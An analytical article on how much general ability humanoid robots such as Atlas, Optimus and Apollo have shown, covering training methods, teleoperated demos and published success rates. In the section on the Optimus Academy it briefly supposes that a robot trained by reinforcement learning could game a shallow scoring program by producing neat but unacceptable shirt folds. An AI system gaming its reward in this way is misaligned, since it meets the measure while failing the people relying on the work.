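3. It turns to a blue bin behind it and moves handfuls of the remaining parts into a wheeled truck.

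Each job starts when the policy receives a new instruction in words. The policy doesn't determine on its own that the cart is empty and the blue bin comes next. Still, the robot determines much more of its own behavior than the hydraulic Atlas did in its parkour, where engineers chose every stunt. Once people have chosen the job, the network selects the steps, stance and grasps.

The disturbances, which Toyota Research Institute describes as "unexpected physical challenges", are harder to interpret because Atlas had already seen examples of how to handle a closed lid when it reopened one on camera. Early versions of the policy could not react sensibly when a part fell on the ground or the lid of the bin closed. The team recorded operators recovering from such mishaps and retrained the network on the larger set of recordings, without needing to change the algorithm.

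This recovery is weak evidence of understanding by the working definition, because the team had trained the policy for it. It does show that the policy can tell an open lid from a closed one and respond to the difference, which is useful. The earlier failure is better evidence about generalisation. A person who had learned to put plates in a bin would not need a separate lesson on closed lids, because they would know the plates have to get inside. The early policy apparently didn't know this. Recovery from a mishap that no operator had demonstrated, such as a heavy drill left on top of the lid, would be better evidence of understanding. Boston Dynamics hasn't reported a test like that.

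The same episode looks more encouraging for factory work, because factories are designed to keep surprises few, and a robot that can learn each common mishap from a batch of recordings may cover most of what goes wrong there. Boston Dynamics says that teaching a new behaviour no longer takes an advanced degree and years of experience, and that "if you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it". On the upper-body stand, the robot used a single policy to tie rope, flip a barstool, spread a tablecloth and handle a 10-kilogram car tyre. Rope and cloth are extremely hard to handle with hand-written programs because they change shape as they move.

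So the method can teach many different skills, provided that somebody demonstrates each one. The post gives no success rates or numbers of trials for the Workshop video or the other tasks, so it doesn't show how reliable any of them was.

### Whether practice on other tasks helps

Boston Dynamics cites accumulating evidence that policies trained on many different tasks generalise and recover better than policies trained on a single task. One reason to expect this is that tasks overlap, so a network trained on examples of hundreds of objects being grasped in many settings should have learned ways of seeing and handling things that carry over to the next task. Russ Tedrake, who leads the work at Toyota Research Institute, says that as the models get stronger they need fewer demonstrations for each new skill.

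Barreiros and colleagues tested this idea on simpler hardware than Atlas, using two robot arms fixed at a table, each with a two-fingered gripper. They compared three kinds of policy with the same network design. A specialist policy learned one task from scratch. A pretrained policy learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which covered more than 500 of the institute's own tasks and included public data from other laboratories. A fine-tuned policy was the pretrained one after further training on a single task.

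The study used 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Each policy normally had 50 real trials, or 200 simulated ones, at each task under each condition. In the real trials, the policies ran in random order, and the person running each trial did not know which policy was in control. This person arranged the objects to match a reference image laid over the live camera view, so that every policy had the same start. Other staff later rechecked about a quarter of the real trials and disagreed about whether the policy had succeeded in about 2 percent of them.

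The tasks ranged from short ones, such as putting a kiwi fruit in the centre of the table, to ones with many steps. To slice an apple, the robot had to core it with a corer, take a knife from a crock, unsheathe it, cut the apple into halves and then slices, wipe the knife, sheathe it again and put it back.

The table counts the comparisons in which one policy's success rate was higher than the other's by more than chance could easily explain. In the remaining comparisons, the success rates were too close to show which policy was better. Tasks are labelled "practised" if they were part of the pretraining data and "new" if they were not.

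| Test | Fine-tuned model better | Specialist better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practised tasks, real, familiar conditions | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Practised tasks, real, changed conditions | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Practised tasks, simulated, familiar conditions | 3 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Practised tasks, simulated, changed conditions | 10 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| New long tasks, real, familiar conditions | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
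| New long tasks, simulated, familiar conditions | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| New long tasks, simulated, changed conditions | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Pretraining clearly helped, and on simulated tasks the models had practised, it helped most when conditions changed. With pretraining, fine-tuned models also needed a fifth to a third as many demonstrations to match a specialist. When setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations beat a specialist trained on all of them, which never completed the task.

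These results support Tedrake's claim about needing fewer demonstrations, but give much less support to the idea that a robot trained this way can do things nobody has shown it. The "new" tasks were new only to the pretrained model, which the researchers then fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task, including 392 for each long task in simulation. They left the model without fine-tuning out of the main comparison because they didn't expect it to succeed at new tasks. They did test it on the five long tasks in a separate simulated experiment, but reported only how much of each task it completed, not how often it succeeded.

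Even on practised tasks, the pretrained model needed fine-tuning to beat the specialist. Without it, the model had some success at every task in familiar conditions, so a single network had learned many skills. But in eight comparisons on real robots, it never beat the specialist and did worse in three. Barreiros and colleagues think this was partly because the model's language component was small, which made it follow instructions unreliably. Their early results with larger models were promising. They also found a mistake in how their software had scaled the pretraining data, which may have reduced the model's performance.

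The changed conditions were also fairly mild. In simulation, they were mostly different lighting, textures and camera angles. On the real robots, they were unfamiliar examples of the same kind of object, extra clutter, or a different copy of the robot. The researchers avoided changes that would have made most attempts fail, since a test that every policy fails can't show which policy is better. That is sensible for comparing training methods, but it means the study doesn't show at what point the added robustness stops helping.

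More pretraining data steadily improved the fine-tuned models, with no sudden jump in ability at the scales tested. That fits gradual progress better than the "emergent behaviors" Boston Dynamics hopes to approach, though much larger datasets might produce different results.

Barreiros and colleagues also warn of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". They could detect many of the effects they found only because they ran more trials than is usual in robotics. Choices such as how to scale the data often mattered more than changes to the network's design. This is a good reason for caution about the Atlas policy, since Boston Dynamics says it evaluates its policies rigorously but published none of the results. The study's results can't replace the missing ones, because its robot arms had no legs to coordinate. Its tasks were also deliberately hard enough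 that policies would succeed about half the time, so its success rates are a poor guide to how well even those arms would do at a job.

### The Georgia training centre

Boston Dynamics has since moved much of this teaching to a Hyundai site. A research version of Atlas had already sorted roof racks at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia in October 2025, The Decoder reported, citing a CBS News broadcast. Boston Dynamics counts its 2025 work for Hyundai as "a completed deployment", but CBS News used the more modest title *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*.

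By the time production of the new Atlas began in January 2026, Boston Dynamics had committed that year's robots to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. Hyundai's robots went to the Robotics Metaplant Application Center, on the grounds of the Georgia plant. The centre began pilot work in June and full operation on 22 September, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. It replicates a production site so that Atlas can practise before going to a real one. The robots are learning to prepare materials for delivery within the plant and to sort parts into the order they are used on the assembly line, a job called parts sequencing.

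Trainers at the centre control Atlas by teleoperation, according to ifeng's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). A film that Boston Dynamics made with Hyundai and Bloomberg's media studio shows Atlas at the centre bending down in front of a car, gripping a wheel with both arms and lifting it, while researchers beside it check monitors. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes the scene as training. The lift is evidence of strength and whole-body coordination, but because people routinely operate the robots there, the footage doesn't establish that a policy, rather than a trainer, chose the movement.

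Boston Dynamics says the promise of a new application in less than a day rests partly on copying one robot's learned behaviour to the rest of a fleet. Figures from Barreiros and colleagues suggest that a day could be enough to teach a simple job. Their real-robot demonstrations lasted about 37 seconds on average. For the long simulated tasks, a fine-tuned model needed less than 30 percent of 392 demonstrations, or fewer than 120, to match a specialist. At 37 seconds each, recording 120 would take a little over an hour. The actual time would be longer, because long tasks take longer than average and operators also need to reset the scene and redo bad attempts. Making the robot reliable enough to leave alone is harder, and in that study the fine-tuned model and the specialist it matched both often performed poorly.

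### What has happened and what is planned

Atlas is not yet in regular use on a production line. As of early December 2026, most of the large figures cited for it are plans.

| Date | Event | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Research Atlas sorts roof racks at the Georgia plant | Done |
| June to September 2026 | Training centre opens | Done, with training under way |
| Early 2027 | Tests in GlobalFoundries' semiconductor plants | Planned |
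| 2027 | Training centre moves to a building about ten times larger | Planned |
| 2028 | Parts sequencing at the Georgia plant | Planned |
| 2030 | Parts assembly | Planned |
| "Next few years" | About 25,000 robots at Hyundai and Kia plants | Planned |

The order of the jobs makes technical sense. A robot that sequences parts has to recognise each one and put it in the right place, but an error of a centimetre often does no harm. Assembly usually requires lining parts up closely and controlling how hard they press together. In 2025, Boston Dynamics still listed touch-based control of gripper force as a research direction.

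Hyundai also wants a factory that can build 30,000 robots a year. Manufacturing Magazine (2026) gives 2028 as the target. The Korea Daily described the factory as already built, but a Hyundai official had called it a plan only days earlier. The plan for 25,000 robots would be stronger evidence of what Atlas can do if it came from an independent buyer. Hyundai owns 88 percent of Boston Dynamics, so it has reasons to commit to Atlas before the robot's abilities are proven.

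A trial at GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, will be a more independent test. The company agreed in November 2026 to try Atlas in its plants, the robot's first trial outside the car industry, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026) confirms that the tests begin in early 2027. Engineers will first identify jobs that Atlas could do and changes the plants would need, then start teaching it particular tasks. Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries haven't said what those tasks will be or how many robots will take part.

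Two four-legged Spot robots at GlobalFoundries' Singapore plant have covered about 900 kilometres since April 2026 and made more than 90,000 inspections, with a mission success rate of 99 percent. Inspection is easier than handling parts because the robot mostly has to walk to the right place and take readings.

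## Tesla Optimus: demonstrations and factory use

Tesla, the American electric-car maker, showed its first working Optimus prototype in 2022 and began building the robot on a high-volume production line in 2026. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects Optimus to bring in about 80 percent of the company's revenue eventually. Boston Dynamics has described Atlas's training in enough detail for outsiders to work out what people contributed to a demonstration, but Tesla has published much less about Optimus. Outsiders who want to know how Optimus produced a particular movement mostly have to rely on short posts by Musk and his staff, press reports based on unnamed employees, and the footage itself.

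### Folding a shirt

On 15 January 2024, Musk posted a short video of Optimus taking a shirt out of a basket, spreading it on a table and folding it. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's hand. In a follow-up post, Musk wrote that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously but certainly would be able to in future, without needing a fixed table and a box with only one shirt in it.

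Musk quickly disclosed the teleoperation himself, but in a separate post that people who saw only the video could easily miss. The video is still often cited as an example of misleading footage, for instance in *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展* (宋, 2026).

The video showed that Optimus's arms and fingers could fold a shirt under skilled control, even though cloth is hard to handle. Because a person was operating the robot remotely, the video isn't evidence of what its control policy could do. Tesla didn't say how many attempts the fold took, or whether it used the recordings to train a policy.

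### The "We, Robot" party

On 10 October 2024, Tesla held an event called "We, Robot" at a film studio near Los Angeles, mainly to present a driverless taxi. Optimus robots walked out among the guests, danced, served drinks, played hand games and chatted. Musk told the audience that the robots would walk among them, but didn't explain from the stage that people were helping to control the robots.

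Details of the remote assistance emerged gradually, mostly from sources other than Tesla. In a video posted by one guest, a robot that was asked about it said a human was assisting it that day. Another guest wrote that someone at the event had told him about the assistance. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Tesla employees had remotely controlled some of the robots' interactions, though the robots could walk without outside control.

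Some people in the industry thought the criticism was overdone. An Nvidia executive argued that remote control also takes advanced technology and is a step towards autonomy, according to *テスラが人型ロボットOptimusの遠隔操作によるデモを自律動作であるかのように披露した*, a page on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, an anonymous site that collects corporate controversies. Both points are right, because keeping a two-legged robot upright in a crowd while someone moves its arms remotely is an engineering achievement, and teleoperation is a standard way to collect training data.

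Human operators helped the robots respond to guests, who could ask for any drink, make any joke or hold out a hand at any moment. Responding sensibly to whatever happens is close to the definition of general ability, and a robot that could have done all this alone in 2024 would have been far ahead of any other. Because operators were involved, the evening was evidence of the robots' balance and hardware, not of general ability. Guests had no good way to tell by looking whether a person was controlling a robot. Tesla hasn't said how it divided the work between people and software for each robot, so it remains unclear whether any of the conversations or handovers were autonomous.

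### Dancing, chores and kung fu in 2025

Tesla made stronger claims about Optimus's autonomy in its 2025 videos. In May it showed the robot dancing. Milan Kovac, who led the Optimus programme until June 2025, said the team had trained the dance in simulation with reinforcement learning and then transferred it to the real robot. Atlas's acrobatics were trained in much the same way, and the dance supports the same conclusions about balance but little else.

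A second video that month was more relevant to general skill. Optimus put rubbish in a bin, swept a table with a brush, tore off a paper towel, stirred a pot, vacuumed and moved a car part, among other tasks. Kovac wrote that a single neural network did all of this in response to spoken or typed instructions, and that it had learned much of it from videos of people. If so, it was a policy for many tasks, the broadest of the five methods. Tesla gave no success rates and didn't say whether the network had trained with the same brush, bin and pot, so the video shows some breadth but not whether the skills transfer to new objects.

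In October 2025, Musk posted a clip of Optimus practising kung fu with a human partner, at roughly the pace of a slow training drill. When asked about it, he said the robot was controlled by AI, not teleoperated. Days later, an Optimus robot struck kung fu poses with the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere in Los Angeles, and Musk told investors that nobody had been controlling it.

If Musk is right, his statement rules out only one of the five ways to produce a movement. A motion-tracking policy that follows a recorded routine can accurately be called "AI". A robot using one would throw its punches and blocks in a fixed order, and a cooperative partner could time his moves to match. Alternatively, the policy could have watched the partner through the robot's cameras and chosen each block in response, which would be much more impressive. The clip would look about the same in both cases. The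 partner could have tested which it was by throwing an unexpected punch, or by walking away to see whether Optimus kept blocking. Tesla hasn't published anything that shows which method it used.

### The fall in Miami

In early December 2025, Tesla had an Optimus robot hand out bottles of water at a promotional event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". A visitor's video shows the robot knocking over some bottles, raising both hands to its face and pulling them away as if taking off a virtual-reality headset, then toppling backwards.

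Many viewers concluded that the robot's operator had taken off the headset while the robot was still copying the operator's arms. They are probably right, because the gesture doesn't help a robot that is losing its balance, and Optimus wears no headset. Alternatively, a policy trained on badly trimmed recordings could have learned that a session ends with both hands going to the face. But that would require a fairly odd mistake in the data, and Tesla had used operators at public events before.

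Tesla does not appear to have explained the fall or disclosed how the robot was controlled. Nobody outside the company knows what caused the fall, or whether an operator ran the whole session or had just stepped in to deal with the spilled bottles. The event's name was the most misleading part. Five months earlier or later, the same robot at the same table might have been running a policy, and visitors would have had to guess whether it was.

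### From motion-capture suits to helmet cameras

Tesla originally trained Optimus much as Boston Dynamics trained Atlas. Employees wore motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets to teleoperate robots or record their own movements. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that Tesla had told staff around the end of June that it was moving to mainly camera-based training. Workers now recorded themselves doing tasks while wearing a helmet and backpack fitted with five cameras.

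Filming workers is attractive mainly because it costs less than teleoperation. A teleoperated demonstration ties up a robot as well as a person, and the operator works more slowly than usual because the robot's hands are clumsier than a person's. A worker wearing a camera helmet doesn't need a robot and can fold boxes or sort parts at normal speed. Kovac had written in May 2025 that human video let the team start new tasks much faster than teleoperation alone.

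The disadvantage of video is that it contains no robot commands. When an operator teleoperates Optimus to pick up a bolt, the recording includes the position of every robot joint, and a policy can learn to output those positions directly. A video of a worker picking up the same bolt contains only pixels, so software generally has to estimate where the worker's fingers were in each frame, find a robot movement that puts Optimus's differently shaped fingers in about the same places, and then train a policy on the result. Each step adds errors. The video also doesn't record how hard the worker squeezed, which some roboticists consider a fatal gap.

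Tesla hasn't published its method for training Optimus, but Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI software team, described three sources of human data on an earnings call in mid-2026, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). Optimus learns from watching factory employees at work, from high-quality demonstrations by specialised data collectors, and from internet videos of people handling things. Internet video is by far the largest source but also the hardest to use, because camera angles vary and the videos rarely show what both hands are doing.

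According to Qué!'s *Tesla pide a sus trabajadores que enseñen a trabajar a Optimus* (2026), some Tesla employees have refused to record training data for Optimus, a robot meant to replace human labour in the company's factories.

In July 2026, Tesla said Optimus would be the first humanoid to learn to work without being programmed, according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026). The claim seems false however it is read, because Atlas had learned to sort Spot's parts from demonstrations a year earlier, without anyone programming that behaviour. Tesla could fairly claim to rely more on passive video than Boston Dynamics does, but passive video is still a kind of demonstration.

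### The Optimus Academy

Musk doesn't think human video will be enough to train Optimus. On Tesla's earnings call of 21 October 2026, he said the company needed to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and let them practise a wide range of tasks in what he calls an Optimus Academy. "We actually need to make a lot of Optimi," he said, as quoted in Stanciuc's *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), the robots start with what they learned from human data, then practise in simulation and the real world, and the results go back into training.

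Tesla has given two main reasons to expect general skill from this. The first is an analogy with its cars. Millions of Teslas record driving data, which the company uses to improve its self-driving software. Optimus has no comparable fleet, and the academy is supposed to make up for that.

The amounts of data would be large. Toyota Research Institute pretrained its model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, and 10,000 robots would produce that many hours of practice in about ten minutes. But the comparison with cars is weaker than it looks. A driver uses the same steering wheel and pedals that the software later controls, so every kilometre driven by a competent person provides a nearly correct example to copy, whereas robot practice records whatever the robot did, including its mistakes. A humanoid robot also has many more things to control. Driving mostly comes down to steering and speed,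 while 宋 reports that the third-generation Optimus has 37 joints plus a new hand.

The second reason is that children learn this way. Musk said toddlers are wobbly at first and learn by playing, and that Optimus needs "to play at scale" to become very good at real-world tasks. Elluswamy called the process self-play and said people learn to get around in the world the same way.

The term comes from games. A chess program can improve by playing millions of games against itself because the rules determine who won, so every game automatically produces a reliable score. When a robot practises folding a shirt, a person or another program has to judge whether the shirt is folded well enough. If the scoring program only checks that the shirt forms a neat rectangle, the robot may learn, through reinforcement learning, to make neat rectangles that no customer would accept. Someone also has to unfold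 the shirt and put it back in the basket. The robot could learn to do this itself, but a person will probably have to step in when it knocks the basket off the table or jams a drawer.

Practice also wears out the robots. A robot that closes its hand every ten seconds for sixteen hours a day does so about 170,000 times a month. The training plan depends heavily on the hand, which Tesla's engineers say is among the hardest parts of the robot to make durable.

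None of these problems is obviously insoluble. Simulation can provide some of the practice without wearing out the robots, and AI models are getting better at judging from video whether a task succeeded. In Toyota Research Institute's study, performance kept improving as the pretraining data grew, at least at the scales tested. Ten thousand practising robots could quite plausibly produce a policy that can do many more tasks and recover from many more mishaps. But neither the car comparison nor the toddler comparison gives much reason to be confident that the policy could do a job it had never practised. To find out, Tesla would have to test it on tasks and in places excluded from the academy.

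The plan is also at an early stage. 宋 reported in November 2026 that some new robots were already going to the academy project. At 500 robots a week, Tesla would need 20 weeks to build 10,000 and 40 weeks to build 20,000, even if none broke or went elsewhere.

### Factory work in 2026

Since 2024, Tesla has described Optimus as doing factory work. In May of that year it released a video of the robot picking up battery cells and placing them in a tray, using a neural network that took in camera images. The company said it was testing robots at a real workstation and that people had to intervene less and less often, but it didn't publish the intervention rate, which is needed to judge how well the robots worked on their own.

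At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said some Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factories and would be doing more complex ones by the end of the year. On an earnings call a few days later, he said Optimus was still in research and development. It had done some basic tasks in the factory, he said, but Tesla wasn't using it there in any material way, and the robots were there more to learn. The two statements are compatible, but the first alone gives quite a different impression.

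Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in May 2026 and converted their line in Fremont, California, to Optimus. Output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to a September report by the technology publication The Information, summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

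According to the report, Tesla uses most of those robots internally for testing, training and data collection, not for productive work. The ones in its factories operate under supervision in tightly controlled areas, and Tesla has programmed them for specific tasks. The company plans to sell a different version from the one it is now producing, because the commercial version has to pass stricter durability tests.

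"Programmed" could mean that engineers wrote scripts for the robots, or that they fine-tuned a general model on one task per workstation. Fine-tuning would fit Tesla's account of its methods better and would be more promising, since the company could move a robot to another job by retraining it. In either case, the robots did a narrow range of work with little independence. Robot production grew roughly tenfold between spring and late summer, but what The Information described in September sounds a lot like what Musk described in January. Tesla may well eventually improve the robots by building more of them, but the number it builds doesn't show what they can do.

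The same report described fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that struggled to maintain quality at higher volumes. Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, focused mainly on the hands.

Musk largely confirmed this picture on the October call, naming the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability as the problems Tesla still had to solve. He said the company had to make sure a robot wouldn't wear out after a month of use. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that an Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts, along with custom gears whose reliability was still in doubt. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but withstand constant wear without healing as skin does. Musk also said Tesla was still working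 through problems with the AI's basic design. A faster Tesla-designed chip, the AI5, is due to go into the robot around April 2027, but more computing power would help only if the rest of the design works.

Some critics think Tesla has made the problem harder than it needs to be. RJ Scaringe, who runs the electric-vehicle maker Rivian and chairs a factory-robot company, told CNN that every degree of freedom adds a motor, a gearbox and a drive. He also said that legs are unnecessary in a factory and that his company's robots have none, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. Scaringe is a competitor, but his argument is sound for a robot that does one job at one workstation. The human shape makes more sense for a robot that has to do hundreds of different jobs, so Tesla's choice depends on a general ability that Optimus doesn't yet have.

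Tesla's financial reports don't help much in judging its progress on Optimus. Tesla said in its third-quarter report for 2026 that the first production-quality robots had come off the line, but 易 notes that the report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue and left the space for production capacity blank.

### The forecasts so far

Musk has given dates for Optimus regularly since 2022.

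| When | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022 | Tesla takes orders in three to five years | Not yet; five years end in September 2027 |
| April 2024 | Sales outside Tesla possibly by the end of 2025 | No sales |
| July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025, and hopefully sales to other companies in 2026 | No material factory use by January 2026; no outside deliveries |
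| January 2025 | Several thousand robots doing useful things by the end of 2025 | No material factory use by January 2026 |
| January 2026 | More complex factory tasks by the end of 2026; sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Supervised work on specific tasks as of September 2026; sales pending |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Pending |
| December 2026 | A very useful robot, made at scale, in about the fourth quarter of 2027 | Pending |

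In the two and a half years between April 2024 and October 2026, the date for outside sales moved back by two years, so the remaining wait shrank from about 20 months to about 14. Tesla has made some progress and now has a working production line, which it lacked in 2024. Still, anyone who assumed that each date would slip by a year or more would have predicted the dates more accurately than Musk.

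At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected "a very useful robot" made at scale "in roughly Q4 of next year", which means late 2027. The Fremont line's eventual target is a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, and he didn't promise to reach it in 2027. In October he had said it would take at least another year and that investors shouldn't expect large sales in 2027.

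Musk was less cautious about homes. He told the audience that his friends might have an Optimus in about a year, according to 东方财富网's *FSD入华、与SpaceX合并进展、机器人量产，马斯克在股东大会回应一切* (2026). Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) also reports him saying that robots could reach consumers' homes in roughly a year. Tesla expects to make its first deliveries to other companies at about the same time, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. It would be surprising if both happened at once, because homes are much more varied than factories and a household has no engineer on hand. A few robots in the homes of Musk's friends, perhaps with Tesla staff watching remotely, could technically fulfil the forecast without being much evidence of general ability.

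### The promised video

On the October call, Musk dismissed many humanoid demonstrations as scripted and said the robots in them would struggle under real conditions. According to Lambert, he also promised that within a month or two there would be a video of Optimus doing tasks that are not pre-programmed. At the shareholder meeting, he said that making a demonstration video is fairly easy, but that it is hard to get a robot to keep working in a real environment without engineers looking after it.

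He is right about many such videos, including most dances and somersaults. But the criticism doesn't apply to all of his rivals. Atlas's parts-sorting policy generated its movements from camera images, and Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng look at least as far along as Tesla. The criticism may well apply to some of Tesla's own clips, including the kung fu.

In an interview in mid-November, Musk promised an "authentic" demonstration within two months, showing how Optimus behaves in everyday interaction. 宋 took this to mean no fixed task sequence, no hidden teleoperation and no ideal conditions. The October promise set a deadline of about 21 December 2026 for the video, and the November one extended it to mid-January 2027. As of 6 December, Tesla does not appear to have released it. 宋 also reported plans for a live demonstration of the third-generation robot at a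 humanoid robotics conference in California on 1 and 2 December, but the accounts of the shareholder meeting by 东方财富网 and Modern Robotics & A.I. mention neither the live demonstration nor the video.

When the video does appear, Tesla could truthfully describe a shirt fold as "not pre-programmed" even if Optimus had practised it ten thousand times in the academy, because nobody would have programmed the fold. To show general ability, Optimus would have to do a task it had never practised, and Musk hasn't promised that.

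One of two other Tesla showings in early December was a live broadcast of "Groktimus", software that combines Tesla's vision technology with the Grok language model and controls a computer in real time to play games. 함 (2026) reports in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* that the companies presented it as relevant to controlling Optimus. It may become relevant, but software playing a game doesn't have to deal with worn fingers or pick up physical objects it has dropped.

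On 5 and 6 December, a real Optimus robot waved to visitors and handled objects on a table at Battersea Power Station in London. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026), which relies on other outlets' reports, describes the event as a staged demonstration and identifies the robot as a V2.5, an older version than the one now in production. It doesn't specify whether a person was controlling the robot.

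## Gemini Robotics on the Apollo humanoid: measured success rates

Boston Dynamics and Tesla have published almost no success rates for the policies their humanoids use to handle objects. Google DeepMind has published some for Gemini Robotics, a family of models that can control several kinds of robot. The humanoid in its tests is Apptronik's Apollo. The figures are Google DeepMind's own and leave out a good deal, but we can still use them to compare how well one model does at different jobs.

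Google released Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025, version 2 on 30 July 2026 and version 2.5 on 10 November 2026. The models before version 2 mostly moved a robot's upper body for tabletop tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Version 2 was the first to control a whole humanoid, including the legs.

### One model plans, another moves the body

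The system pairs an embodied reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, with a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The ER model breaks a request into steps and passes them to the VLA one at a time. It also determines when a step has succeeded and the next can begin.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) gives the example of packing a suitcase for a trip to London. The ER model looks up the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, chooses suitable clothes and sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA divides this into segments of a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket out of the wardrobe. It can also write a short note before moving, such as "move the gripper to the left". These notes help because a simple phrase is easier for the model to turn into a movement than a complicated request.

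The team tested how much the planner adds, using eight long tasks on two kinds of two-armed tabletop robot, ALOHA and Franka. In one task, the robot had to search the web to find out how to sort rubbish, and in another it had to remember how a desk was arranged and restore it. The VLA scored at most 44 percent alone and often close to 80 percent with the planner. These progress scores give partial credit, so a robot that completes eight of nine steps gets a high score even though it has failed the task.

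The team also tried a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the planner, and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better planning. The VLA was the same in both columns, but the failures it caused also fell, from 13 to 9 percent. Clearer instructions may have helped, or the difference may be chance. With the better planner, bad plans and bad movements caused equal numbers of failures, so improving only one of the models would still leave many failures.

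Judging when a step is finished is hard because the model has to do it before the situation changes. If it takes two seconds to detect that the cup is in the gripper, the robot may have dropped the cup by then. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains that the newer planner processes live video instead of still snapshots, so it can detect a failure partway through a movement.

### From a sentence to footsteps

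Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a demonstration in which Apollo 2 receives the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. Parada doesn't list the intermediate instructions, but if the two models divide the work as they did in version 1.5, the sequence would go roughly like this:

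1. The ER model finds the can, the shelves and the green bin in the camera images, and tells the VLA to fetch the can.
2. The VLA walks Apollo to the table. It has to stop where the arm can reach the can without the legs hitting the table.
3. The VLA closes the fingers around the can and lifts it.
4. The ER model judges from the video that the can is in the hand, and tells the VLA to put it in the green bin.
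5. The VLA walks to the shelves, lowers the body and lets go of the can over the bin.
6. The ER model checks that the can is in the bin and ends the task.

Apollo gets its goal from words and finds the objects by sight, so in principle an operator could send the can to a different bin by changing one word, while a motion-tracking policy would need a new recording. But Apollo has to get every step right, including the walking, and one successful run doesn't show how often it succeeds. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

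It is less clear how much of the walking the VLA controls. On Atlas, the network outputs positions for the hands and feet, and a separate controller keeps the robot from falling. Parada describes the new VLA as controlling humanoids "from feet to fingertips" but doesn't say whether it commands the leg motors itself or relies on a similar controller. The answer matters for judging how much the VLA has learned about balance, but much less for whether the robot gets the can into the bin.

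In an example from Gemini Robotics 1.5, Apollo was packing objects into a white bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The next instruction the VLA generated for itself was to pick up the bottle with the left hand, a sensible response to the bottle's new position. The Gemini Robotics Team doesn't report a recovery rate or specify whether the training data included similar slips. The missing training detail is important because Atlas could cope with a closed lid only after training on demonstrations of one.

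### Learning from other robots' bodies

Demonstrations on humanoids are scarce because the robots are expensive and difficult to teleoperate. Laboratories have far more recordings from tabletop arms, but a command that closes a gripper on one robot might turn a wrist on another, so a model can't copy commands directly from one robot to another.

Gemini Robotics 1.5 uses a training method called motion transfer to get around this. According to the Gemini Robotics Team, the method aligns data from different robots and extracts what their movements have in common. To close a drawer, for instance, any robot has to push the front of it with some part of its body. A model that learned this pattern separately from the joint commands could reuse it on a new body. The main text of the report measures the method's effect but doesn't explain the mechanism, so outsiders can't tell whether the model represents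 movements this way.

To measure the effect, the team trained one version of the model on data from a single robot, a second on data from all three robots, and a third on the same data with motion transfer. It then tested each robot on tasks demonstrated only on a different robot.

The results depended on how much data each robot already had. ALOHA had plenty, and adding other robots' data did little for it until the team also used motion transfer. Franka had a moderate amount and benefited from both. Apollo, the humanoid, had the least and gained more than the others from the extra data, which accounted for most of its improvement. Motion transfer added less on top, and the team suggests that the method may work less well when the robots' bodies are very different.

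Apollo still completed some tasks that people had demonstrated on ALOHA but not on a humanoid. This is real transfer between bodies, similar to learning to drive a van after driving a car, but it is different from learning a task without any demonstrations.

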